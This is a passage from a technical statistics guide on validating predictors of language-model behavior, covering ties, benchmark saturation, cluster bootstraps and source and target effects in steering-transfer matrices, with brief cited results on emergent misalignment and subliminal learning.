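*Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares these versions on six items. Put in terms of behaviors, the outcomes are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Predictor P gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so its only mistake is to swap the last two. Predictor Q gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it orders the last two correctly but predicts differences among the four zeros. The table adds Spearman's ρ to the paper's figures.

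| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| τ-a | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| τ-b | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| τ without ties | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.93 | 0.60 |

P is better, Q is better, or the two are nearly equal, depending on the measure. As a remedy, Deutsch and colleagues propose pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs that the predictor either orders correctly or correctly predicts to be tied. Predictors whose scores have many decimal places almost never produce ties, so this measure would be unfair to them unless small differences were treated as ties. That requires an extra threshold, which the researcher has to fit to data.

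Whether a predictor should get credit for predicting ties depends on whether the tied items are really equal. Deutsch and colleagues study expert ratings of translations, in which up to 53 percent of pairs are tied, mostly because neither translation contains an error. Those ties are probably real. But a behavior that never occurs in 100 prompts could still have a true rate as high as 3 percent. Predictor Q may have ordered the four zeros correctly, with too few prompts to confirm it. In that case, the data are not enough to tell whether P or Q is better.

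Ties can also remove groups from an analysis unnoticed. If every run for one behavior has an outcome of 0 percent, the correlation within that behavior is undefined, and software typically leaves it out of the average. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded one measure's scores into a few wide buckets, its average correlation rose sharply because the scores in the hardest groups had become constant and those groups dropped out. A within-group average should therefore be reported with the number of groups it includes.

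### Small errors without skill

Suppose five models score 93, 94, 95, 96 and 97 percent. Someone who guesses 95 for every model is never wrong by more than 2 points and has an average error of 1.2 points. The guesses contain no information about which models are better, and their R squared is 0.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) used smaller models to forecast the accuracy of larger ones on twelve benchmarks. The average error was 0.5 percentage points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 1.5 points on LBPP, a set of programming problems. Relative to the scores, those errors were 0.55 percent and 13.4 percent, which implies that the models solved about 93 percent of SciQ and 11 percent of LBPP. Much of the difference in relative error comes from dividing by a much higher score on SciQ.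 As a fraction of the questions the models got wrong, the SciQ error was about 7 percent.

Saturated benchmarks also do little to separate rival forecasting methods. Krajewski and colleagues compared their formula with a more flexible one, and on SciQ the two formulas' errors differed by less than a tenth of a point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the errors were 5.6 and 8.1 points.

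The remedy is to report the error of a constant guess beside the predictor's error. For forecasts over time, the guess should be the latest known score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) forecasts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an older method. That is a clear improvement, but accuracy on some tasks stops rising as models grow, and on those tasks the latest score would already be an excellent forecast.

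Comparing a predictor with a constant can understate how good the predictor is, though. If the five models above had each answered 500 questions, chance would account for about half of the variance in their scores, so even predictions equal to each model's true accuracy would reach an R squared of only about 0.5. An R squared near zero among saturated scores therefore does not prove that the predictor is useless.

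### The share of the remaining gap

Some researchers adjust for the ceiling by dividing each gain by the room that was left for it. If a model's score on some behavior was a before training and a′ afterwards, the share of the remaining gap closed is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a).

Dividing a change in score by the gap between the starting score and 1 gives a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 a value of 0.5, which seems reasonable because the rise closes half of the gap. But a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 gets −1.0, while an equal fall from 0.50 to 0.45 gets −0.1. Losses have no fixed limit because the denominator approaches zero near the ceiling, whereas gains can never exceed 1.

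Liu and colleagues met this problem when they measured how training on one value changes a model's adherence to others. They kept the formula for gains but divided losses by a, so that no loss could score below −1. An appendix compares the two rules, and two others, on the results for one model:

| Scoring rule | Average on the trained value | Average size of effect on other values | Lowest cell | Spearman correlation with bounded rule |
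|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, graded judgments | 0.33 | 0.18 | −0.79 | – |
| Bounded, yes-or-no judgments | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.92 | 0.96 |
| Unbounded | 0.33 | 0.38 | −6.20 | 0.98 |
| Raw difference | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.97 |

The lowest cells for the bounded rule, the unbounded rule and the raw difference could all reflect a single fall from about 0.89 to 0.19. That drop is large, but the unbounded rule makes it look six times as large as the best possible gain.

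The rules rank the cells almost identically, so the choice of rule should barely affect a Spearman correlation between a predictor and the matrix, but it does affect averages. Under the unbounded rule, training appears to affect other values more strongly than the value it targets (0.38 against 0.33). Under the bounded rule, it appears to affect other values only about half as strongly as the targeted one. Pearson correlations and R squared are also sensitive to outliers.

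The bounded rule treats gains and losses near the limits very differently. Suppose training has no effect on a value that starts at 0.95, but measurement noise moves the score up or down by 0.02 equally often. The rule scores the upward error as +0.40 and the downward error as −0.02, so noise alone would produce an average effect of +0.19. Near the floor, the bias is negative. The raw difference avoids this bias, but it can't show a gain of more than 0.05 for a value that starts at 0.95. Reporting results under both rules, with the starting scores, would let readers check whether a finding depends on the ceiling.

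### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by its standard error and converted the result into an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means the models are indistinguishable. Twenty-nine benchmarks scored at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Saturation did not clearly differ between benchmarks with public and private test questions, but only four had private ones.

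The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice. To prevent very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions as the effective sample size. A test with 10,000 questions was therefore treated as if it had 100, which makes its standard error ten times as large. When they used the full number instead, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category (out of five), although the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a Spearman correlation of 0.92). The index also counts benchmarks as saturated when the best models are bunched together at a low score, so it does not measure only ceilings.

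In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured more directly how much scores could still rise. Their headroom score is close to one minus the average result, with extra weight for capable models and a small adjustment for recent progress. In data up to April 2026, it was 0.09 for GSM8K, 0.12 for the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 0.63 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Despite the low headroom on AIME 2025, 61 of the 117 models had a published result for it, compared with 56 for Humanity's Last Exam.

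Saturation makes close comparisons unreliable first. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) describes a test of 899 questions on which the leading model stayed first in 94 percent of random half-samples, but gaps of less than about 2 points were too small to resolve. A predictor of such scores can correctly identify the strong models, but we can't tell whether it correctly orders models with similar scores.

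### From probabilities to right and wrong answers

Accuracy discards information even in the middle of the scale, because each answer counts only as right or wrong. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how this makes scores harder to predict. For each question in several multiple-choice benchmarks, they correlated performance with training compute across models from the same family.

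On one science benchmark, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write, had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90 percent of questions. Counting only the probability assigned to the listed options reduced that share to 40 percent, and converting the probabilities into right or wrong answers lowered the correlations further. The correlations fell because accuracy also depends on how much probability the wrong options receive. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 is right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over three wrong options, but wrong if it all goes to one. The Brier score, a smoother measure based on squared errors in the probabilities, did not restore the lost correlation because it also depends on the wrong options.

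Later studies reach different but compatible results on how serious the problem is. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing data and found that performance closely followed a linear trend, after a transformation, in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the setup could alter the trend completely. Krajewski and colleagues forecast accuracy directly from computing power with an average error of about 2 points, for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power as those used for fitting. However, they trained all their models in a consistent way, while Lourie and colleagues compared many different setups. Krajewski and colleagues also left out of the fit any run within 5 points of chance, because scores near the floor were too noisy, so their success does not show that anyone can forecast a model's progress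 from results at the floor alone.

Token probabilities are a good remedy when a task has one correct answer and the researcher has access to the probabilities. They show progress long before accuracy changes. But the user usually cares about the answers, so the researcher still has to predict answers from probabilities, and much of the predictability is lost in that step. Open-ended behavior, such as harmful advice, has no single correct text whose probability could be the score, so the nearest substitute is a graded judgment of each answer.

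### Stretching the scale and counting the limits

Converting rates to logits spreads out scores near 0 and 100 percent, but it magnifies their noise by the same factor. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the standard error of the logit is about 1 / √[n·p(1 − p)]. With 100 prompts, this is 0.2 at a rate of 50 percent, 0.46 at 95 percent and 1.0 at 99 percent.

Rates of exactly 0 or 100 percent have no finite logit, so researchers often add half an answer to the counts of both harmful and harmless answers. Going from 0 to 1 harmful answer in 100 then raises the logit by 1.1, while going from 50 to 51 raises it by 0.04. Adding a tenth of an answer instead would lower the logit for zero harmful answers from −5.3 to −6.9, so the correlation can depend on an arbitrary constant. A logistic regression on the raw counts avoids the constant and gives uncertain cases less weight. Neither approach solves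 the problem of the two clumps. In the example with six behaviors, if each rate came from 100 prompts, converting to logits would lower the Pearson correlation only from 0.97 to 0.91.

Reporting how many scores lie at the limits takes almost no effort, and health researchers do it routinely. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* uses a common rule, under which a scale has a floor or ceiling effect if more than 15 percent of people get the lowest or highest score. Thresholds vary, and *The genetic technologies questionnaire in the Greek-speaking population* uses 10 percent. The count is worth reporting for predictors too. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which tests whether models' ratings of their own answers predict correctness, 37.3 percent of confidence ratings were at the maximum, but only 6.0 percent of effort ratings were at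 the corresponding limit.

Counting the saturated scores is not enough to show whether saturation has hidden an effect. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect* describes a dispute over a psychology replication that failed to find that thoughts of cleanliness soften moral judgments. One critic blamed a ceiling effect because many participants had given the maximum rating, but another analysis of the same data concluded that the ceiling could not explain the failure.

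More data or harder prompts would provide better evidence than another transformation. A researcher needs about 2,500 prompts to measure a behavior that occurs 1 percent of the time as precisely, in logits, as one that occurs 50 percent of the time can be measured with 100 prompts.

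## Resampling whole groups: the cluster bootstrap and its limits

Since extra runs do not add behaviors to a study, an analysis that counts every run as an independent observation overstates what the study can show about behaviors in general. In the worked dataset, the standard test gives the correlation of 0.74 across twelve runs a p-value of about 0.006. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the predictor and the outcome were unrelated. On the averages of the four behaviors, where the correlation is 0.76, the same test gives 0.24. (With four points, this p-value is simply one minus the size of the correlation, so only a correlation above 0.95 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05.)

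### What a grouped observation is worth

The Moulton factor expresses the loss of information as a number. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, define it as the true variance of a regression slope divided by the variance from the ordinary formula. If each group has m observations and every pair within a group is equally correlated, it is

1 + (m − 1) · ρₓ · ρᵤ.

Here ρₓ is the correlation between the predictor values of two observations from the same group, and ρᵤ is the correlation between their regression errors. Suppose a study has 50 runs per behavior, with ρₓ = 0.8 and ρᵤ = 0.5. The factor is 1 + 49 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20.6. Because a standard error is the square root of a variance, ordinary standard errors are too small by a factor of about 4.5. A thousand such runs from 20 behaviors provide about as much information as 49 independent runs.

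The two correlations multiply because shared errors tilt the fitted line only when the runs that share them also have similar predictor values. If all the runs for one behavior come out ten points too high but their predictor values are scattered at random, the line mostly moves up. The ordinary standard errors can also be too large. This happens when a researcher tries the same set of predictor values for every behavior, which makes ρₓ slightly negative and the factor 1 − ρᵤ. It is rare, since researchers usually measure the predictor rather than choose its values.

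For a simple average, such as a model's accuracy, the factor is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same group. Survey statisticians call this the design effect. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that even very small correlations can matter when groups are large.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the same reasoning to language-model benchmarks. Many of them ask several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. For n questions with scores sᵢ and average s̄, the clustered standard error is

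SE(clustered)² = SE(ordinary)² + (1/n²) · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If scores in a group tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The last column of the table works backwards from the ratio to the correlation it would require if all groups had the same size.

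| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered SE divided by ordinary SE | Implied correlation within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 |

Only DROP exceeds three. RACE-H needs little correction because it has about three questions per passage and their scores are only weakly related.

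### Drawing groups instead of observations

Formulas like Miller's exist for averages and regression slopes. For a Spearman correlation, or any other statistic, the researcher can use a cluster bootstrap:

1. From the G groups in the study, draw G groups at random with replacement.
2. Keep every observation in each drawn group, and include a group twice if it was drawn twice.
3. Recompute the statistic on the new dataset.
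4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95 percent interval.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) follows these steps, treating each test question as a group because the researchers ran each question under several steering conditions. The procedure assumes that the groups are independent, but makes no assumption about how observations within a group are related.

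How much the cluster bootstrap widens an interval varies a lot. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) has 15 tasks with five attempts each, and resampling whole tasks typically gives intervals about 1.5 times as wide as treating the attempts as independent. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares research proposals from four models, with six pairwise judgments for each set of background literature. Resampling the 200 sets instead of the 1,200 judgments widened the intervals by 11 to 27 percent, but the ranking of the models was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

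Data can often be grouped at more than one level. Runs belong to behaviors, for instance, and behaviors may belong to broader categories such as dishonesty. Grouping too finely makes the intervals too narrow, while grouping too coarsely wastes information and leaves few groups to draw from. MacKinnon and colleagues discuss two rules of thumb, which are to use the coarsest feasible level or the level that gives the largest standard error. They consider the second safer when there are few coarse groups. Trying several levels also helps. In *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of models that predict what happens next in videos, grouping the 27,000 trials by video accounted for nearly all the dependence, and coarser groups only widened the intervals.

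Subtracting group means corrects for pooling, but an interval for a within-group correlation should still come from resampling whole groups. The subtraction removes only disturbances that affect all members of a group equally. If a flaw in the test prompts for one behavior distorts some runs more than others, part of the dependence among those runs remains.

### Nested and crossed data

In a nested bootstrap, the researcher draws groups and then draws members with replacement within each one. Ogunade used this method to compare the accuracy of two language models from the African-language study. The smaller model was more accurate by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the 15 languages.

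| What Ogunade resampled | 95 percent interval for the difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Examples | +0.009 to +0.035 |
| Languages, then examples within them | −0.035 to +0.083 |

The first interval suggests that the smaller model is reliably better, but the second is consistent with either model being better. The intervals differ because the gap between the models varies widely by language. The smaller model was 22 points better on Igbo and 14.5 points worse on Amharic, and it did better in only seven of the 15 languages. The second interval is about 4.5 times as wide as the first. With 600 examples per language, a within-language correlation of only 0.03 is enough to make it that much wider.

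Redrawing the members within each group is usually unnecessary. The observed group averages already contain the noise from their members, so redrawing the members counts that noise twice. With groups as large as Ogunade's, this widens the interval by only 2 or 3 percent, but with three runs per behavior the excess could be substantial.

Models and tasks are crossed rather than nested when every model attempts every task. Two scores can then be related because they share a model or because they share a task. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyzed a method that draws rows and columns of the table independently and keeps the cells where they intersect. (Tables whose rows and columns are both behaviors raise a further problem, because their entries share behaviors in both directions.) For R models and C tasks with no missing scores, the variance of the overall average is

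σ²(models)/R + σ²(tasks)/C + σ²(noise)/(RC).

A bootstrap that draws single cells divides the model, task and residual variances all by RC, the number of cells. With 20 models, 50 tasks and all three variances equal to 1, the true variance of the mean is 0.071, but this bootstrap gives about 0.003. Owen's approximation for the two-way bootstrap gives 0.077, which makes the standard error about 4 percent too large.

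Owen cites a proof by McCullagh that no bootstrap is exactly right for crossed data, even for a plain average, so a method that slightly overestimates the variance is a reasonable compromise. But when models and tasks barely differ and nearly all the variation is noise, the estimate is about three times the true variance. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) found that with three crossed factors it can be about seven times the true variance.

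In an early use of the two-way bootstrap, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) applied it to a problem much like validating a predictor. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* examines automatic scores meant to predict human ratings of summaries. They split the summarization systems and the input texts into halves, computed an interval for the correlation on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times on each of three datasets.

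| What the team resampled | Share of intervals containing the other half's correlation between system averages |
|---|---|
| Input texts only | 58 to 70 percent |
| Systems only | 76 to 81 percent |
| Both | 82 to 98 percent |

A 95 percent target is too strict for this test because the correlation on the other half is itself a noisy estimate. If both halves are equally noisy, a correct 95 percent interval would contain that correlation only about 83 percent of the time. By that standard, resampling both gives adequate or somewhat wide intervals, and resampling only the texts is still clearly insufficient.

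The width of the interval depended more on the number of systems than on the number of texts. For ROUGE-2, a common automatic score, the interval for Kendall's τ was 0.49 to 0.74 on a dataset with 58 systems. It was −0.09 to 0.84 on a dataset with 16 systems, even though that dataset had twice as many texts.

### Too few groups to draw from

The cluster bootstrap uses the groups in the study to estimate how much groups differ from one another, so it needs a reasonable number of them. With four groups there are only 35 distinct resamples, however many times the computer repeats the draw. In the worked dataset, the average rate of harmful answers is 35 percent, and a cluster bootstrap over the four behaviors gives an interval of 15 to 55 percent. The standard interval for an average of four values, based on the t distribution, runs from −3 to 73 percent. A rate can't be below zero, but the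 width of this interval better reflects the uncertainty from having only four behaviors.

The bootstrap interval is about half as wide for two reasons. Resampling G groups gives a variance only (G − 1)/G as large as the usual estimate, and the percentiles don't account for the error in estimating that variance. If the group averages follow a normal distribution, a 95 percent bootstrap interval from four groups contains the true value only about 81 percent of the time.

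For the correlation in the worked dataset, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of −0.83 to 0.98, compared with 0.30 to 0.92 from the ordinary formula for twelve independent runs. The wider interval shows that four behaviors are too few, but its endpoints are unreliable because about a third of the draws contain only two distinct behaviors, and two clumps of points almost always have a correlation close to 1 or −1.

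Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the failure on real benchmark results. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each math problem, made from a template by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and compared their score with the full-set score. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. With ten templates, ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the full-set score only 51 percent of the time, and a cluster bootstrap over templates raised this to 85 percent.

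Results were worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu drew 40 tasks from eight, four, two or one of these repositories.

| Repositories in the sample | Coverage of a 95 percent cluster bootstrap interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | 91 percent |
| 4 | 82 percent |
| 2 | 53 percent |
| 1 | 0 percent |

With one repository, every resample is the same and the interval has no width. Ordinary intervals, which ignore the repositories altogether, still had a coverage of 83 percent in that case. Resampling groups can therefore be worse than doing nothing when the groups are very few and only weakly related internally. (The typical share of variance between repositories was just 3 percent.)

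*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found a similar weakness in Miller's clustered standard errors. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies treating averages as normally distributed in large samples. The paper tested intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions and a known true accuracy. Even with 100 independent questions, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time. In small samples of grouped questions, neither ordinary nor clustered standard errors gave intervals with correct coverage. This is consistent with Miller's results for benchmarks with hundreds of groups, but most studies of predictors have far fewer behaviors than DROP has passages.

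### Comparing the remedies

*Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) reports that standard tests can produce too many significant results when there are five to thirty groups. The worked dataset has only four groups, so it shows how much the choice of method matters. All the p-values below come from the same twelve runs.

| Method | p-value |
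|---|---|
| Runs treated as independent | 0.006 |
| Clustered standard error, normal distribution | 0.0009 |
| Clustered standard error, t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom | 0.045 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0.125 |
| Correlation between the four averages | 0.24 |
| Permuting whole behaviors | 0.33 |

The intended correction in the second row makes the result look more significant than it would if the groups were ignored. The line is fitted to four behaviors and follows them closely, so the residuals are too small, and the clustered standard error of the slope is only 6 percent larger than the ordinary one. Using the normal distribution then assumes that this standard error is known exactly.

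The easiest improvement is to replace the normal distribution with a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. With four groups, an effect must then be 3.18 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* uses 14 degrees of freedom for its 15 tasks, and all its significant results stayed significant. But the t distribution cannot fix a standard error that is too small, such as the 0.045 in the table.

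The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron and colleagues proposed, keeps every group in every resample. The researcher first fits a model in which the predictor has no effect and records the errors. For each resample, the researcher multiplies all the errors in a group by the same random sign, +1 or −1, adds them back to the fitted values and recalculates the slope divided by its clustered standard error. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the absolute value of this ratio is at least as large as in the real data.

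MacKinnon and colleagues recommend this method for most regressions with grouped data. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), which has 22 tasks as groups, the method raised the main p-value from 0.0002 to 0.0018, so the conclusion held. Four groups, however, allow only 16 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign in a pattern changes only the direction of the ratio, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six groups.

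A permutation test shuffles outcomes among behaviors, keeping each behavior's outcomes together. Four behaviors can be arranged in 24 ways, and eight of these give a correlation at least as strong as the real one in either direction, so the p-value is 0.33. Even a perfect ordering could not give a p-value below 2/24, or 0.083. The test needs no standard error, which is a considerable advantage with few groups, but it assumes that the behaviors would be interchangeable if the predictor were useless. This assumption is doubtful if some behaviors have many more runs than others.

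Hierarchical models treat the groups as draws from a distribution and estimate how widely it spreads. Bowyer and colleagues used a Bayesian version in which each task has its own accuracy, scattered around the model's overall accuracy. Of the methods they tried, only this one had correct coverage for grouped questions at every sample size. The test favored it because they generated the data from the same model and prior assumptions they used in the analysis. When they generated data under different assumptions, its coverage was generally still no worse than that of the standard methods. With only a handful of behaviors, a hierarchical model is probably the best way to get an interval, but the result will depend heavily on the researcher's assumptions about how much behaviors differ.

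Earlier data can replace some of those assumptions. Qiu estimated the design effect from other problems or from other systems' results and widened the ordinary intervals accordingly. Coverage rose to between 93 and 98 percent, even for the sample from a single repository, but fell as low as 76 percent for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. The method also requires earlier results with the same kind of grouping, which rarely exist for a new predictor.

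Adding groups helps more than any of these corrections. Suppose a developer has 60 runs to allocate and the product ρₓρᵤ is 0.4. With 15 runs for each of four behaviors, the Moulton factor is 6.6, so the 60 runs are about as informative as nine independent ones. With three runs for each of 20 behaviors, they are about as informative as 33.

### When the groups are the only ones of interest

Resampling groups makes sense if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about groups outside the study. A company that serves only Ogunade's 15 languages and wants the model with the higher average accuracy across them should keep all 15 in every resample and redraw only the examples within each language. The resulting interval would be close to Ogunade's narrow one, and the company could reasonably choose the smaller model. Ogunade rejects that interval because the study's question concerns African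 languages more generally.

Qiu's results on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, show the same distinction. When the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from sample to sample, ordinary intervals, which don't correct for groups, covered the true value only 58 percent of the time. When the mix was fixed, they covered it 99 percent of the time, although the subjects and levels differed just as much in difficulty.

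In intermediate cases, where a researcher samples t groups at random from a complete list of T, the part of the variance that comes from differences between groups is multiplied by 1 − t/T. If a safety team tests a random 45 of the 60 behaviors in its policy, this part of the variance is a quarter of what the usual formula gives, provided the team draws conclusions only about those 60. The reduction does not apply to a forecast about a behavior that is not on the list.

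## Behaviors that respond to almost any intervention

Entries in the same row of a transfer matrix share a source, the behavior a researcher trains or steers, and entries in the same column share a target, the behavior the researcher then measures. Some targets change regardless of the source, so a predictor that only identifies those targets can correlate strongly with the whole matrix.

### Source effects and target effects

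The additive model splits each entry into four parts:

M_ij = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + rᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the average of the matrix. The source effect aᵢ is the average effect of source i on all targets, minus μ. The target effect bⱼ is the average response of target j to all sources, minus μ. The remainder rᵢⱼ is specific to the pair. *Additive and multiplicative effects network models* (2018) reviews this decomposition for network data, where it dates from 1979 and is called the "social relations model".

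In the following invented example, a developer steers a model in three ways and measures how much three other behaviors increase, in percentage points.

| | Target X | Target Y | Target Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering A | 3 | 7 | 17 | 9 |
| Steering B | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Steering C | 3 | 13 | 17 | 11 |
| Average | 2 | 10 | 18 | 10 |

The target effects are −8, 0 and 8, and account for 93 percent of the variance. The source effects are −1, 0 and 1. A predictor that scores X as 1, Y as 2 and Z as 3 for every source has a correlation of 0.96 with the nine entries. But it gives the same prediction for Y under all three kinds of steering, while the actual effect ranges from 7 to 13.

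*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports a matrix made up almost entirely of target effects. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Zhao and Zhong told a teacher model to love one of 30 colors, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. They then asked the copy for its favorite color and measured how the probability of each color had changed. The original model answered "blue" 88.5 percent of the time. After 43 of 471 training steps, blue had become less likely for 29 of the 30 teacher colors, while most other colors had become more likely. These changes revealed very little about which color the teacher loved.

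A model's sensitivity to intervention can also be mistaken for evidence that it shares a mechanism with another model, such as a common representation of misalignment. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) took steering directions from one misaligned model and mapped them into another. The mapped directions substantially reduced the bad behavior in 6 of 12 combinations, but they failed every test of specificity. The paper's explanation is that the receiving model was probably just sensitive to disturbances in that part of its activation space.

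### Testing for pair-specific skill

Double centering removes both kinds of effect. From each entry, the researcher subtracts the averages of its row and its column and adds back the overall average:

M̃_ij = M_ij − M̄(row i) − M̄(column j) + M̄.

The researcher does the same to the predictor and correlates what is left. Suppose a second predictor in the example gives 0, 6 and 9 for steering A, 2, 5 and 8 for B, and 1, 4 and 10 for C. Its correlation with the raw effects is 0.88. After double centering, the first row of effects becomes 2, −2, 0 and the first row of the predictor becomes −1, 1, 0. The predictor's signs are also opposite to those of the effects in the other two rows, and the correlation is −1. The raw correlation hides the fact that the predictor gets the direction of every pair-specific difference wrong.

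Some predictors pass this test. Zhao and Zhong double-centered everything before comparing six predictors across 12 combinations of traits and training methods. The predictor that added the teacher's activation shift to the untrained model had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81, including the diagonal of the matrix, where source and target are the same trait. For the colors at the end of training, leaving out the diagonal lowered this predictor's correlation from 0.80 to 0.74, and that of a predictor based on the teacher's number preferences from 0.63 to 0.50. A claim about side effects should use the lower figures. Without the diagonal, each column average omits a different source, so the simple formula is no longer exact and the researcher should fit the additive model by least squares.

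The per-target mean, a baseline for the same problem, predicts each entry as the average effect on that target across all other sources. In the invented example, its correlation with the effects is 0.92, higher than the second predictor's 0.88. The comparison should run across targets because, within one target, leaving out a high value lowers the average of the others, which makes the baseline's correlation exactly −1 by construction.

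An experimenter can also hold the target fixed and change the source. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained models on documents about fictitious characters with two unrelated habits, such as loving owls and loving acacia trees. Later fine-tuning on one habit brought out the other in 49 to 93 percent of answers from one of the models. Fine-tuning on a similar habit that the documents didn't mention, such as loving cats or eagles, brought out that other habit in only 0 to 10 percent. So the second habit did not emerge after just any fine-tuning.

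*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison along a row instead. Its net steering effect is the effect on the intended value minus the average effect on the others, so it is zero if steering raises everything equally. For four values in answers about climate policy, the net effect was 5.9 percentage points with ordinary steering and 14.0 after a correction for overlap between the directions. These two figures are averages over all four values, so the source and target effects cancel. The score for a single value still includes its target effect, so an easily moved value will look well targeted.

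### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Ong and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how much the target matters. They steered three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, at five strengths on 96 prompts and sampled four answers each time. Gemma-4-31B scored every answer for all 67 behaviors, nearly all on a scale from 1 to 4. Each matrix entry is the change in a target's score over the range of strengths that left the text coherent. They counted a direction as a source only if it reliably changed the behavior it was meant to change, which left 52, 52 and 47 sources in the three models. Between 33 and 50 percent of the side effects were statistically significant, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points.

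Their forecaster learns only from unsteered text. A linear map estimates how a steering direction will change the activations a few layers later. For each target, a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict the behavior's score) converts that change into a forecast. The table compares the forecaster with simpler methods.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
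| Variance in effect size explained by the target alone | 45% | 34% | 49% |
| By the source alone | 8% | 15% | 5% |
| By both together | 53% | 49% | 54% |
| Top five picks that are among the largest tenth of effects: per-target mean | 54% | 44% | 42% |
| The same: forecaster | 25% | 34% | 26% |
| Correct signs among the top tenth of predictions: forecaster | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| The same: cosine similarity of the steering directions | 66% | 75% | 67% |

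Each target's average response is clearly better than the forecaster at finding the largest side effects. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the average requires measurements from other sources and the forecaster doesn't. But anyone who has already steered a model in several ways has those measurements.

The direction of an effect depends much more on the source. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative raised the use of examples by 0.91 points and steering toward minimal answers lowered it by 0.92, so the two effects nearly cancel in an average. When Ong and colleagues ranked targets from the most suppressed to the most amplified, the forecaster's rank correlation with the measured order was 0.35 to 0.39 for new sources, compared with 0.15 to 0.26 for the per-target mean. The forecaster predicted the sign correctly in 68 to 78 percent of cases, compared with 50 to 58 percent for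 always guessing the more common sign.

There is weaker evidence that predicting signs requires the forecaster. The cosine similarity between two steering directions predicted signs almost as well, and the difference was within the margin of error for each model. The forecaster's practical advantage is that it needs a steering direction only for the source, so it also works for behaviors that nobody has managed to steer.

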